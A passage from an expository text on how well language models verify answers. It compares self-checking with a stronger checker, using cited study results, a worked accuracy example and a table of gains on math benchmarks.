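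How well a model catches wrong answers also depends on the strength of the model that gave them. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 models checked one another's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger models' wrong solutions tended to be consistent throughout.

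A stronger first step can thus reduce the benefit of a check in two ways, by answering fewer unanswerable questions and by making its remaining errors harder to detect. Suppose half the questions are unanswerable. If the first step answers half of those and the check rejects 68% of these answers, the check adds 17 percentage points to accuracy. If a stronger first step answers only 10% of them and the check rejects 17% of these answers, the check adds 0.85 points. If the stronger first step also answers 85% of the answerable questions correctly, wrongly rejecting 2% of those correct answers would cancel the gain.

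These rejection rates come from mathematics, but Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and reasoning, some of them based on short passages. All the questions had answers, so the study did not test whether a checker can recognize when a passage doesn't contain the answer.

On problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving were also better at checking, but on hard problems extra ability made little difference. Checkers also rejected more correct answers as the problems got harder, often because they had compared the answer with a faulty solution of their own.

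Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, compared self-checking with a stronger checker under the same conditions. Small open models solved each math problem four times. If the answers differed, a checker assessed the competing solutions and could overrule the most common answer. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to always taking the most common answer.

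| Test | The same model checks | gpt-oss-120b checks |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −3.3 points | +5.0 points |
| MATH-500 | −2.3 points | +5.9 points |
| JEEBench | −2.2 points | +3.5 points |

The two columns differ only in the checker. The loss on JEEBench could be due to chance. On GSM8K, a model checking its own solutions was 1.6 times as likely to approve a correct one as a wrong one. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the ratio was 47.5. Agrawal and colleagues had estimated that a checker would need a ratio above 32.4 to justify overruling an answer that three of the four attempts agreed on.

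For an evidence check, the same ratio is (1 − f) / (1 − r). Chen and colleagues' NLI model reaches about 3.8 on SQuAD 2.0, well above the self-checkers' ratios but far below gpt-oss-120b's. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because a checker can recalculate a mathematical result but can only reread a passage.

The misreadings in this experiment are more relevant to evidence checks. The checker had to quote the conditions in the problem and mark whether each solution respected them. In one problem, each lawn mowing after the first four earned $4. A model checking itself quoted this condition correctly, then approved a solution that counted $4 for every mowing. The quotation format also limited the stronger checker, which gained 5.6, 9.6 and 12.7 points on the three tests when it could assess the solutions freely.

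The experiment can't show why gpt-oss-120b did better, since it was larger than the other models, came from a different family and had been trained in reasoning. Training in verification may also improve self-checking. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that even small models judged their own solutions much more accurately after such training.

Agrawal and colleagues did not test whether gpt-oss-120b would do better still by solving the problems itself. That alternative is especially attractive in reading comprehension. When the context is long and the answer short, processing the context takes most of the compute, so a stronger model could answer the question with about as much compute as it would need to check an answer. A separate checker is then most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first model. Choosing a checker from another model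 family may help, but the fact-checking experiment by Pavlíček and colleagues showed that this doesn't guarantee different mistakes.
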